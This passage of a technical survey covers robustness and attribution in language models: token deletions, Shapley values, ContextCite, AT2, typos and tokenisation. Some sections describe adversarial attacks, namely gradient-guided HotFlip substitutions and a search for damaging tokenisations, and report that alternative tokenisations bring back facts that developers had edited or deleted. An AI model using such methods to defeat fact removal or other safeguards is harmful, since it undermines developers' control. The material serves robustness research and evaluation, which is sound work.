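| Block attention to it | Unchanged | The position numbers skip a value |

**Cutting the token out** is the most common choice. It sometimes leaves ordinary English, as in "The Tower is in", and sometimes a fragment. It also moves every later token one place to the left. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position in the text, so each of those tokens gets a different vector. Llama models encode the distances between tokens instead, so only the distances between tokens on opposite sides of the deletion change.

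**A neutral replacement** keeps the other tokens in their positions, but it isn't clear what counts as neutral. Bau Lab lists padding tokens, mask tokens and the average of all embeddings among the options. A mask token suits BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words. Most next-token models are trained without mask tokens, and training usually excludes padding, so neither token reliably works as a blank for them.

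Zeroing a token's embedding leaves its position in the sequence. In a Llama model, the first layer's attention score for a zero vector is 0. The softmax turns this score into exp(0) = 1 before dividing by the total, so the empty position still takes some attention away from the real tokens. The first layer's attention heads also copy information from earlier tokens into the position, so it is no longer empty in later layers. In GPT-2, the position isn't empty even at the first layer, because its position vector remains.

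**Blocking attention** prevents every other position from attending to the token, in all layers and heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses this method. Since information travels between positions only through attention, the result is the same as deleting the token but keeping the later tokens' old position numbers. Comparing blocking with ordinary deletion therefore isolates the effect of the shift in position. If removing a token changes the prediction only when the later tokens shift, the token's content probably isn't the reason.

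Monteiro Paes and colleagues used BERT to replace deleted words with others that fit the sentence, and found no measurable benefit over simply dropping the originals. They tested this on summaries and questions about long passages, where most of the text remains after any one deletion. In a five-word prompt, the gap itself could matter much more. A useful check for short prompts is to delete each token in two ways and be suspicious of any token whose score is high in only one.

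### One-token deletions in GPT-5.2

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, applied leave-one-out to OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.2. Their questions came from CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect from templates. They ran each question 100 times to measure the model's usual accuracy, then another 100 times for each token they removed, so a 100-token question takes 10,100 runs.

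GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs. When Clarke and colleagues removed "hard" from "hard-working" in the prompt, its accuracy fell to about 0%. The word was part of a variable's name and did not affect the correct answer, so the model's answer should not have changed. On another question, which differed from the first mainly in its variable names, the model's accuracy was only 8%. Removing any one of several seemingly unimportant tokens raised it to nearly 100%.

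Sampling noise can't explain changes this large. If 100 runs out of 100 give the same answer, the answer's true probability is at least 97%, with 95% confidence. Going from 97% to 3% takes a shift of about 7 in the logit difference between "yes" and "no", if the runs sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities. At a low temperature, which exaggerates differences between logits before sampling, a much smaller shift would have the same effect. Small changes in accuracy are less certain. Clarke and colleagues label tokens whose removal changes accuracy by at least 4 percentage points, but for a question with a baseline accuracy of 8%, the standard error of such a difference is also about 4 points.

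Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models rely on superficial patterns, which losing a token can disrupt, rather than formal causal reasoning. Their other deletions support this more directly. Removing the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, without which the questions have no definite answer, lowered the overall accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. They also trained a simple classifier on features such as the first two probabilities in the question, and it reached 87% accuracy without any causal reasoning.

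Another possible explanation for the one-token result is that the model may have been guessing because it had to answer before finishing a calculation, and incidental words could easily sway a guess. The questions in this experiment ask for the overall probability of an event, which requires some arithmetic. GPT-5.2 got 74.9% of such questions right when it answered immediately and 99.1% when it could reason first, and Clarke and colleagues seem to have used the version that answers immediately. The experiment shows that some of these answers are extremely fragile, but repeating the same deletions with reasoning switched on would be necessary to find out whether the fragility persists.

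The contrast between the experiments also shows that average accuracy can hide flips. If a deletion turns 10% of answers from right to wrong and another 9% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 1 percentage point even though 19% of answers changed. A study of robustness should report both the change in accuracy and the number of questions whose answers flipped.

### Redundant clues and Shapley values

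Leave-one-out fails when two parts of a prompt carry the same information. For example, given the prompt "The city with the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower is", a model might need only one of the landmarks to predict "Paris". Deleting either one then leaves the prediction unchanged, so both get a score of zero, even though deleting both removes the prediction.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this problem by considering every combination of deletions. Imagine starting with none of the n tokens and adding them back in random order. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment when that token is added:

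φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here S runs over all sets of tokens that don't include i, and f(S) is the score when only the tokens in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in S come before i in a random order. The values always add up to the score for the full prompt minus the score for the empty one.

Two clues have only two possible orders. The Louvre raises the probability of "Paris" from 0 to 1 if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, ½, and the Eiffel Tower's is the same.

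The table compares this case with one in which the model needs both clues.

| Clues present | Probability of "Paris" if either suffices | Probability of "Paris" if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| Louvre only | 1 | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Leave-one-out score of each clue** | 0 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of each clue** | ½ | ½ |

Shapley values divide the credit fairly, but they are the same whether the prediction needs both clues or either one is enough. The prediction is far more fragile when it needs both, because deleting either clue destroys it. Leave-one-out scores distinguish the two cases, but when either clue is enough, they suggest that neither matters. Using both measures is more informative, since a high Shapley value with a leave-one-out score near zero suggests that a token has a backup.

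An exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of the tokens, which takes about a million runs for 20 tokens and a billion for 30. In practice, researchers either average over a sample of random orders or group the tokens into larger units.

### Fitting a formula to random deletions

It is possible to estimate the effects of many deletions from a small number of runs by deleting several things at once. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed such a method to find which sentences in a document led a model to make a particular statement. It works as follows:

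1. Choose a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with probability ½, and cut out the rest.
2. Run the model on what remains and record the probability p of the original output.
3. Repeat 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the results from which sentences were present.

The formula is

log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's attribution score. The left-hand side converts the probability, which can't go below 0 or above 1, into a quantity that a straight line can predict without running into those limits. The output can be a whole statement or a single next token.

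In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to a document of 98 sentences on the weather in Antarctica. It estimated 98 weights from only 32 runs, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 99. Ordinarily, 32 measurements can't determine 98 unknowns, but ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes weights in proportion to their size and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This works when only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this is often so, counting a sentence as relevant if removing it changes the probability of the output by a factor of at least 2. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of their separate effects.

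The ContextCite paper tests its method on summaries and answers written by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One test removed the one, three or five prompt sentences that each method scored highest, and measured how far the log-probability of the output fell. With 32 runs per example, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, average attention weights and a measure of similarity in meaning. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each sentence separately, so by definition no method can beat it when the test removes only one. Other methods can beat it when the test removes several, because it doesn't measure their combined effect.

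In the other test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether the scores could predict the effects of new random deletions. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects, which is 1 when the deletions fall in the same order on both. ContextCite's correlations were high. This partly eases a concern raised by Bau Lab, whose course page cites research finding that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can't represent purely additive functions.

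But a high rank correlation doesn't rule out strong interactions. In the example where either clue suffices, fitting a linear formula directly to the probabilities gives each clue a weight of 0.5 and a constant of 0.25. The formula predicts 0.25 with no clues, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, while the true probabilities are 0, 1 and 1. It wrongly predicts that deleting one of the two clues lowers the probability, yet its predictions have a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true values.

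The random subsets also differ greatly from the original prompt, which limits their use for measuring robustness. In the Antarctica example, each run was missing 49 of the 98 sentences on average. The weights therefore describe what a sentence contributes when about half the document is gone. This is useful for finding clues that other sentences can replace, but it may poorly predict the effect of deleting one sentence and leaving the other 97 intact.

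### From sentences down to words

MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, reduces the number of runs by scoring whole sentences first. It then splits the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, leaves the other sentences whole, and scores everything again. For a document of 50 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on single words takes 1,001 runs, including one on the full document. Scoring the sentences first takes 51. If MExGen then splits the top three sentences into words, the second round takes 107 runs, one for each of the 47 whole sentences and 60 words, which brings the total to 158.

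The saving depends on the first round finding the right sentences. If two sentences contain the same clue, leave-one-out scores both near zero, so MExGen splits neither. A sentence can also score near zero, and so not be split, if it contains one word that supports the prediction and another that opposes it, because their effects cancel when both are deleted.

MExGen can use other scoring methods in place of leave-one-out, such as C-LIME and L-SHAP. C-LIME fits a linear formula, as ContextCite does, but stays close to the original prompt by deleting only a few units at a time. It needs about 5 to 10 runs per unit. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by considering only combinations of neighbouring units.

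Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these methods by removing the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the text, and measuring how quickly the output changed. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for four of their eight combinations of model and dataset. Higher values are better, but they can only be compared within a row. PartitionSHAP, an existing method that approximates Shapley values for blocks of text, had at least as many runs as the others.

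| Model and task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, news summaries (XSUM) | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| DistilBART, news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Flan-UL2, news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, question answering (SQuAD) | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

Across all eight combinations, the better of C-LIME and L-SHAP beat leave-one-out by 0% to 11%. Leave-one-out therefore performs well on these tasks for the number of runs it needs, since C-LIME needs several times as many. Deleting fewer units at once also seems to help. C-LIME clearly outperformed a standard version of the same technique that deletes larger groups, when both used the same units and number of runs. However, this comparison covered only one model and dataset, and the test removed at most 20% of the text,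 which favours a method that stays near the full prompt.

Many commercial services don't reveal probabilities. For these, MExGen generates a new output after each deletion and scores how similar it is to the original. These scores are only a rough substitute for log-probabilities. For DistilBART's summaries, the rankings based on text similarity had a correlation between 0.43 and 0.58 with those based on log-probabilities. How convincing an explanation looks is not a good test of whether it predicts the effects of deletions. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought a similarity-based explanation was more faithful to the model, while 35% preferred the one based on log-probabilities.

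Asking the model which parts of the text it used takes even less compute but is less accurate. When DeepSeek-V3 ranked the parts of its own input, the area under the curve was 10.5 on XSUM and 13.5 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 12.7 and 14.1 for C-LIME. The gap was much larger for Granite-3.3-8B, a smaller model, when the test used log-probabilities (9.5 compared with 18.9 on XSUM).

### Estimating deletions from a single run

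Another way to save runs is to predict a deletion's effect from the model's internal activity on the full prompt. Attention weights can help because they determine how much each position takes from every other, but many attention heads attend to tokens that have little to do with the answer. Averaging the weights worked nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry propose, learns which heads to trust. The score of token i is a weighted sum of the attention it receives:

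scoreᵢ = Σ over heads h of θ_h · a_h(i)

Here a_h(i) is head h's attention to token i when the model produces the output, and θ_h is a learned coefficient for that head. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 heads and therefore 1,024 coefficients. To learn them, the researchers used 2,000 examples and, for each one, blocked attention to a random half of the tokens 32 times. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted the effects of the blocking as well as possible.

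In one example, the prompt contained a report of a football game, and Phi-3.5-mini listed a kicker's three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One attention head attended strongly to exactly those three numbers in the report, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging attention over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, whereas AT2 highlighted the tokens about the field goals.

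Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new prompt takes less than half the time of one run, even when AT2 has to recompute the attention weights. AT2 uses less total compute than ContextCite, at 32 runs per prompt, after about 2,000 prompts. In tests on three models, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate formula to many deletions for each example, and better than using gradients or average attention. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

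AT2 has some drawbacks for measuring fragility. It requires access to attention weights, which rules out most commercial models. Like ContextCite, it also learns from prompts with half their tokens missing. And because its scores are added together, they can't represent a clue that becomes important only when another disappears.

An earlier method gets its scores from one run without any training. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, split the logits into one part for each input token and a remainder that belongs to no token in particular:

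z = z′₁ + z′₂ + … + z′ₙ + b

The split is possible because most of a transformer's calculations are linear once certain quantities are fixed. Oh and Schuler record the attention weights and scaling factors from the original run, and replace each curved activation function with its tangent line at the input it received in that run. They can then follow each token's contribution through all the layers, and the contributions add up exactly to the original logits. To "delete" a token, they subtract its contribution from the logits and recompute the probabilities.

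The sum is exact, but subtracting a token's part from it isn't equivalent to deleting the token, because the attention weights stay as they were. Suppose a single attention head provides the answer in the two-clue example. It gives half its attention to each clue, and a clue with all the attention would add 4 to the logit for "Paris". The head therefore adds 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, and the decomposition credits each clue with 2. Subtracting the Louvre's part leaves 2. But if we delete the Louvre from the prompt, all the head's attention moves to the Eiffel Tower, and the head still adds 4. Like the Shapley value, the decomposition divides the credit equally and incorrectly suggests that losing one clue would weaken the prediction.

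Oh and Schuler applied the method to OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. They found that the most influential words were mainly those that often occur with the predicted word, as "wedding" does with "groom". Earlier occurrences of the predicted word itself also had a strong influence. Grammatical links mattered less, and links between expressions for the same person or thing added very little. The scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradients. Oh and Schuler didn't compare the scores with the effects of actually deleting words, so it is unclear how well the scores predict those effects.

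The method takes one run, but that run is slow because it has to keep a separate vector for each pairing of a position with itself or an earlier position. For 1,000 tokens, that means 500,500 vectors in each layer instead of 1,000.

### The smallest set of deletions that causes a flip

We can measure how close a prediction is to changing by finding the smallest set of tokens whose deletion changes the top token. The size of this set is an adversarial margin measured in deletions. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the question about "hard-working" had a margin of one. If the model needs both of two clues to predict "Paris", the margin is one. If either clue is enough, the margin is two, provided that no other deletion changes the prediction.

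Without a guarantee about how the model behaves, we can be certain that a set of deletions is the smallest that flips the prediction only by trying every smaller set. A prompt of 100 tokens has 100 single deletions, 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four. Checking all singles and pairs is practical for a small model. If none of them flips the prediction, the margin is at least three deletions. Beyond that, a search usually gives only an upper limit on the margin.

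A practical search uses attribution scores to choose candidates:

1. Rank the tokens by how much their deletion should reduce the logit margin.
2. Delete them in that order until the top token changes, running the model after each deletion.
3. Put the deleted tokens back one at a time, and leave each one in if the flip remains without its deletion.

Suppose the margin is 0.8 and a linear formula predicts that deleting the three strongest tokens would reduce it by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Deleting the first two should bring the margin to −0.1 and cause a flip. If the model's actual margin is still 0.1, the search deletes the third as well. The final step restores any tokens it can without undoing the flip, so every remaining deletion is necessary. A completely different, smaller set of deletions may still cause a flip.

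The choice of score affects what the search finds. When either of two clues suffices, leave-one-out gives both low scores, so the search may delete many irrelevant words. Shapley values and formulas fitted to random subsets rank both clues at the top, so the search finds the pair after two deletions. ContextCite usually fits its formula to the probability of the original output, but a token can remain the top prediction with a probability well below 50%, so the logit margin is a more direct target.

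Some flips have little to do with fragility, because the deletion removes a word the model needs, such as "Eiffel" or the final "in". A count of deletions is most meaningful when the experimenter deletes only words that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "hard". The count also depends on how the experimenter fills the gap. A flip with a margin of only a few hundredths may be numerical noise.

A flip can also correct a mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to select the most relevant sentences for questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require information from more than one document. Llama-3-8B gave better answers on average with only the top 2 to 16 sentences than with the full text. For such prompts, a small flipping set may consist of distracting sentences, and deleting them makes the answer more reliable.

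## Replacing words and changing how text is split into tokens

Deleting a word often breaks the sentence, which may itself change the prediction. Many of the changes that occur in a deployed model's input, such as a typo, a synonym or two words in the wrong order, leave the text readable. Measuring their effect takes one run on the original text and one on the edited text. Interpreting the result is harder, because changing one letter can replace several tokens, and changing a word can make the original answer wrong.

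### Six kinds of edit in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

Chan and colleagues compared six kinds of edit under the same conditions. They took 300 passages of at least 128 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and edited 5%, 30% or 50% of each. The table gives the results at 5% for the smallest version of GPT-2. Loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token, and it was 3.92 for the unedited passages. The last column shows how much the generated text changed, from 0 (identical) to 1.

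| Edit | What it does | Loss per token | Change in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Puts random letters, digits or punctuation in place of characters | 6.10 | 0.54 |
| Typos | Puts neighbouring keys in place of characters | 5.91 | 0.51 |
| Random tokens | Puts any token from the vocabulary in place of a token | 4.81 | 0.18 |
| Random words | Puts a random alphabetic token in place of a word | 4.67 | 0.21 |
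| Shuffling | Reorders one stretch of neighbouring tokens | 4.37 | 0.11 |
| Synonyms | Puts a dictionary synonym in place of a word | 4.21 | 0.13 |

A loss of 3.92 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens was about 1 in 50. This fell to about 1 in 440 when 5% of characters were replaced, and to about 1 in 80 when 5% of tokens were shuffled. Shuffling affects only about six neighbouring tokens in a passage of 128. Its effect on the generated text varied widely between passages, with a standard deviation (0.145) larger than the mean (0.111).

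The loss figures probably overstate the damage, because Chan and colleagues seem to have computed the loss on the edited text, which would include the corrupted tokens themselves. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the average loss on tokens drawn uniformly from it is at least ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8 nats, however the model distributes its probability. Making 5% of the tokens random therefore adds at least 0.05 × (10.8 − 3.9) ≈ 0.35 to the loss, out of a total rise of 0.89, even if the model predicts every other token as well as before. Scoring the same unedited continuation after both versions of a passage would avoid this problem.

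Chan and colleagues also compared the model's hidden states on the clean and edited text. Similarity was lowest after character edits and typos, and stayed fairly high after shuffling. They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring states differ. At the higher edit rates, character edits and typos lowered this dimension in the early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other edit. This suggests that the edits differ in how they disturb the model as well as how much, which the output scores alone can't show.

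A typo usually changes the number of tokens, so the fiftieth hidden state in one run may belong to a different word from the fiftieth in the other. This misalignment causes some of the low similarity between hidden states after typos. A large internal change also isn't necessarily harmful. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that rewriting a text without changing its meaning strongly shifted the geometry of a model's internal representations, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning.

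The choice of models is a more serious limitation, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the larger of the two Qwen2.5 models has only 1.5 billion parameters. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) provides broader evidence on typos. It tests 18 openly available models on typos simulated using each language's keyboard layout. Typos consistently lowered performance, especially on text generation and reasoning tasks, and larger models were not reliably more robust.

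Edits of this kind can also change which model looks better. *Brittlebench* measures how much of the variation in a model's scores comes from task difficulty and how much comes from prompt wording. According to *perturber*'s summary of the results, wording accounted for up to half of the variation, and a single kind of edit reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

### Random and gradient-guided substitutions

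The gradient-guided search that Chan and colleagues compared with random substitutions is a version of HotFlip, a method from 2018 that estimates the effect of every possible replacement from a single gradient. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of the token at some position. As *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets out, the estimate is

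change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the present token and its replacement. Suppose that g is (2, −1) and the present token's embedding is (0.5, 0.5). A replacement at (1.0, 0.2) should raise the loss by 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3, and one at (0.4, 0.9) should lower it by 0.6. The estimate assumes that the loss changes along a straight line between the two embeddings, which is rarely accurate over such a distance. Chan and colleagues therefore used it only to draw up their shortlist.

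The table compares the loss per token after random and guided replacements at the same positions, for three of the six models.

| Model | Random, 5% | Guided, 5% | Random, 30% | Guided, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

At 5%, the guided replacements raised the loss by 0.53 to 0.65 more than the random ones in all six models. Because the positions were the same, the difference must come from the choice of replacement.

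It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the gradient. The guided attack tried up to 50 tokens at each position and kept the one that raised the loss most, while the random control tried only one. In a separate test on GPT-2 at 30%, the loss was 8.52 with random tokens, 8.91 when the attack tried only the token the gradient ranked highest, and 11.65 when it tried 100 candidates. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the attack leaves a token unchanged if no candidate raises the loss. Still, much of the increase in loss seems to come from trying many candidates. A control that tried 50 random tokens at each position and kept the worst would show how much the gradient adds.

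The guided edits had a smaller advantage over random ones on the generated text. At 30%, GPT-2's generated text changed by 0.64 with guided replacements and by 0.57 with random ones. If the loss includes the replaced tokens, the attack can raise it by inserting tokens that are hard to predict, even if they don't change what the model writes next.

### Why one changed character can alter several tokens

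Most language models use a tokeniser built by byte-pair encoding. The method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large sample of text. Common words therefore become single tokens, while rare strings stay split into several.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* illustrates how a typo can change tokenisation, using a small vocabulary that contains every single letter and the pieces "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The word "revolution" is one token. If someone types "revolutian", neither "revolution" nor "ution" matches, so the tokeniser splits the word into "re", "v", "ol", "u", "t", "i", "a" and "n". The wrong letter replaces one token with eight and shifts every later token seven places. The model also has to infer the word's meaning from pieces that rarely occur together in its training data.

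A prediction can flip even when the number of tokens stays the same. In one example in *perturber*, swapping two easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", turned a right answer into a wrong one this way.

Program code is convenient for studying these effects because many changes to its spacing and naming do not change what the program does. In *TOKDRIFT*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) give the example of ".factorial", which a tokeniser split into ".factor" and "ial". Adding a space after the dot changed the tokens to "." and " factorial", and a model that had mistranslated the program then translated it correctly.

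They tested nine models of 1.3 to 70 billion parameters on fixing, summarising and translating programs in Java and Python. Six rules changed the style of names, such as from sortedList to sorted_list, and 18 rules added spaces. Test programs checked whether each output was correct. Li and colleagues define sensitivity as

sensitivity = outputs that changed between right and wrong / inputs that the rule changed

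Average sensitivity was 9.26% for naming rules and 8.29% for spacing rules. Averaged over the models, however, no rule changed accuracy by more than 2.9 percentage points, and several changed it by less than 0.1, because some answers improved while others got worse. The largest single drop in accuracy was for Llama-3-8B on Java, from 43.15% to 34.88%, when a space followed every operator. The largest model in each of the three families was less sensitive to spacing than the smaller ones, but size had no consistent effect on sensitivity to naming.

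These results don't isolate tokenisation, because the rules also change the characters. An unusual style can disrupt a model's predictions however the tokeniser splits it. On GitHub, Java code with a space inside an empty pair of brackets is about 700 times rarer than code without one, and the rule that adds this space was one of the more disruptive. Li and colleagues offer more direct evidence by comparing programs in which a rule changed how names were split with programs in which it didn't. For the largest Qwen model, sensitivity to naming rules was 10.57% when the split changed and 6.58% when it didn't. The two groups of programs may differ in other ways, such as length, and some flips may come from numerical noise, especially in long outputs.

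### The same text, split differently

An experimenter can isolate the effect of tokenisation by keeping every character the same and changing only how the text is split. The small vocabulary above allows nine ways to split "revolution", from one token for the whole word to ten single-letter tokens. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of a text, but the tokeniser always produces the same one, called the canonical tokenisation. Models are trained almost entirely on canonical tokenisations.

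Ordinary users can't choose how their text is split, because the tokeniser does it for them. Anyone who runs an open model can choose a different split by supplying the token numbers directly. Different splits also arise when developers change a model's tokeniser after training, for example to cover another language better.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* reports that a Llama model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned on questions about the letters inside words, answered 94.0% of such questions correctly with canonical tokenisation. Accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the researchers drew splits at random, with every possible split equally likely. Questions about letters are an unusually hard test because a different split changes the information being tested. On general multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell much less,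 for example by 6.8 points on a set of easy science questions and 1.9 points on questions about everyday physical tasks.

The worst case was far worse than the average. The researchers also searched for the most damaging split of each question by maximising

max p(wrong option) − p(right option)

where the maximum runs over the wrong options. The search makes small changes to the split and keeps those that increase this difference, and the answer flips once it is positive. Under this attack, the small model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%, although the text of every question remained identical. Fine-tuning on a variety of random splits removed the drop under random splits almost completely, and with the best method the model still answered 69.6% correctly under attack. This defence adds nothing to the cost of running the model.

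Results in English may overstate how robust models are to changes in how text is split into tokens. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) note that earlier research had found models largely robust to different splits in English. They tested three models on six tasks in 27 languages. Across languages, random splits reduced average scores by the following percentages of their original values.

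| Model | Score with canonical tokenisation | Drop with random splits | Drop with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The models' ranking depends on how the text is split. Gemma's performance dropped least with random splits, and Qwen's dropped least when text was split into single characters. Languages that the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces per word were more sensitive. Ghosh and Jyothi excluded nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's tokeniser already splits them almost into single characters. This leaves hardly any room for a different split, so a small drop in performance would be weak evidence of robustness.

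Splitting the same text differently can bring back information that developers have tried to remove. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found that 38.6% of alternative tokenisations produced the old answer in models with edited or deleted facts. A test that uses only canonical tokenisation can therefore miss much of a model's behaviour.

A different split never changes what the text means, so any flip it causes is unwanted. Edits to words don't have this advantage.

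### Edits that should change the answer

If a prompt asks for the largest of several numbers and someone changes "largest" to "smallest", the answer should change. A model that keeps its original answer is wrong, but a metric that only counts how often predictions change would record it as robust.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for both kinds of error using 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews. They edited each problem up to ten times in succession and gave every version to commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one series they deleted more and more of the description, and in another they swapped one important word at each step, such as "max" for "min". They ran the models' programs on the original problem's tests, so a pass suggested that the model had solved the original problem despite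 the edits.

After the heaviest deletions, the models' programs still passed in about 85% of cases. Ismailov and Asanova describe this as deleting 90% of the prompt, but their stated procedure removes 10% of the remaining tokens at each step, and ten such steps would remove only about 65%. Either way, the models seem to have relied on something other than the description. One clue was the name of the function they had to write, which the deletions left intact. With a neutral name in its place, the median pass rate fell to 65%. The models had probably recognised a familiar problem from what was left, so this kind of stability doesn't show that they read the prompt well.

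Swapping important words made 54% of the programs fail the original tests, which Ismailov and Asanova count as a reaction to the change. The other 46% passed as if nothing had happened. The true rate of adaptation could be higher or lower than 54%:

- A program can fail because it is simply wrong. Even without any edits, 8% to 15% of problems remained unsolved.
- A program can pass because the swap made no difference to the tests. Claude Sonnet 4, which was also one of the tested models, chose the swaps, and nobody wrote new tests for the edited problems.
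- The figure combines prompts with one swap and prompts with as many as ten. By the tenth step, the pass rate was below 30% for most of the models that didn't use extended reasoning.

The experiment is good evidence that models often ignore important changes, but it doesn't measure how often they respond correctly. Measuring that would require a new set of tests for every edited problem.

Minimal pairs, which are texts that differ in only one or a few words, allow a closer look at what the model responds to. An example is "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, put such pairs into prompts and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for a correct and an incorrect version. A model passes if the correct version has the lower perplexity. They then asked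 how much of the difference comes from the words that make one version wrong, which they call pivotal tokens:

proportion = differences in perplexity at the pivotal tokens / total difference

The differences are absolute values. If the perplexities at two pivotal tokens differ by 6 and 3, and those at all the other tokens differ by 3 in total, the proportion is 9/12 = 0.75. A second version subtracts the share of a typical token and accounts for whether the difference favours the correct prompt.

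Across four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, accuracy was not correlated with this proportion, so a model could do well on a task even when much of the difference lay elsewhere in the text. On the second measure, pivotal tokens explained at most half of the difference for pronouns like "herself" and for sentences that need a living subject or object, but sometimes explained all of it for sentences with two possible meanings.

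A proportion below 1 doesn't establish Prins and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely partly on unexpected cues, although the conclusion may be true. A language model reads from left to right, so an out-of-place word can reasonably make the words after it harder to predict. Even how predictable the full stop is depends on whether the sentence seems complete, and the full stop accounted for part of the difference in some tasks. The measure is more useful for finding suspicious cases than for proving that a model got the right answer for the wrong reason.

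### Recording both kinds of error

A measure can cover both wanted and unwanted changes in the prediction if the experimenter decides in advance which token each edited prompt should produce. For a harmless edit, the expected token is the model's original top token. For an edit that changes the meaning, it is the new correct answer. The score is the expected token's logit minus the highest logit among all other tokens. A positive score means the model kept or changed its answer as expected. The table gives an example with invented logits.

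| Prompt | Expected token | Logits (8, 3, 5) | Margin of expected token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest of 3, 8 and 5 is | 8 | 4.0, 1.0, 1.5 | 2.5 | original |
| The largset of 3, 8 and 5 is | 8 | 2.6, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.2 | correctly unchanged |
| The largest of 8, 5 and 3 is | 8 | 1.8, 1.2, 2.0 | −0.2 | unwanted flip |
| The smallest of 3, 8 and 5 is | 3 | 3.1, 2.4, 1.0 | −0.7 | missed change |
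| The largest of 3, 2 and 5 is | 5 | 0.5, 1.2, 3.0 | 1.8 | correctly changed |

Two of the four edits flip the top token, but only one of those flips is a mistake. The other mistake occurs on the prompt with "smallest", where the top token should change but stays at 8. We can measure these mistakes with two rates, the share of harmless edits that flip the top token and the share of meaning-changing edits that fail to flip it. Both are 50% here. Reporting them separately matters because a model that ignored its prompt would score a perfect 0% on the first but 100% on the second.

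Edits that change a prompt's meaning should start from prompts that the model answers correctly, because otherwise it has no correct answer to change. It also helps to count separately the cases in which the model switches to an answer that is wrong for both the original and the edited prompt. If it had answered 5 to the question about the smallest number, it would have responded to the edit but still been wrong.

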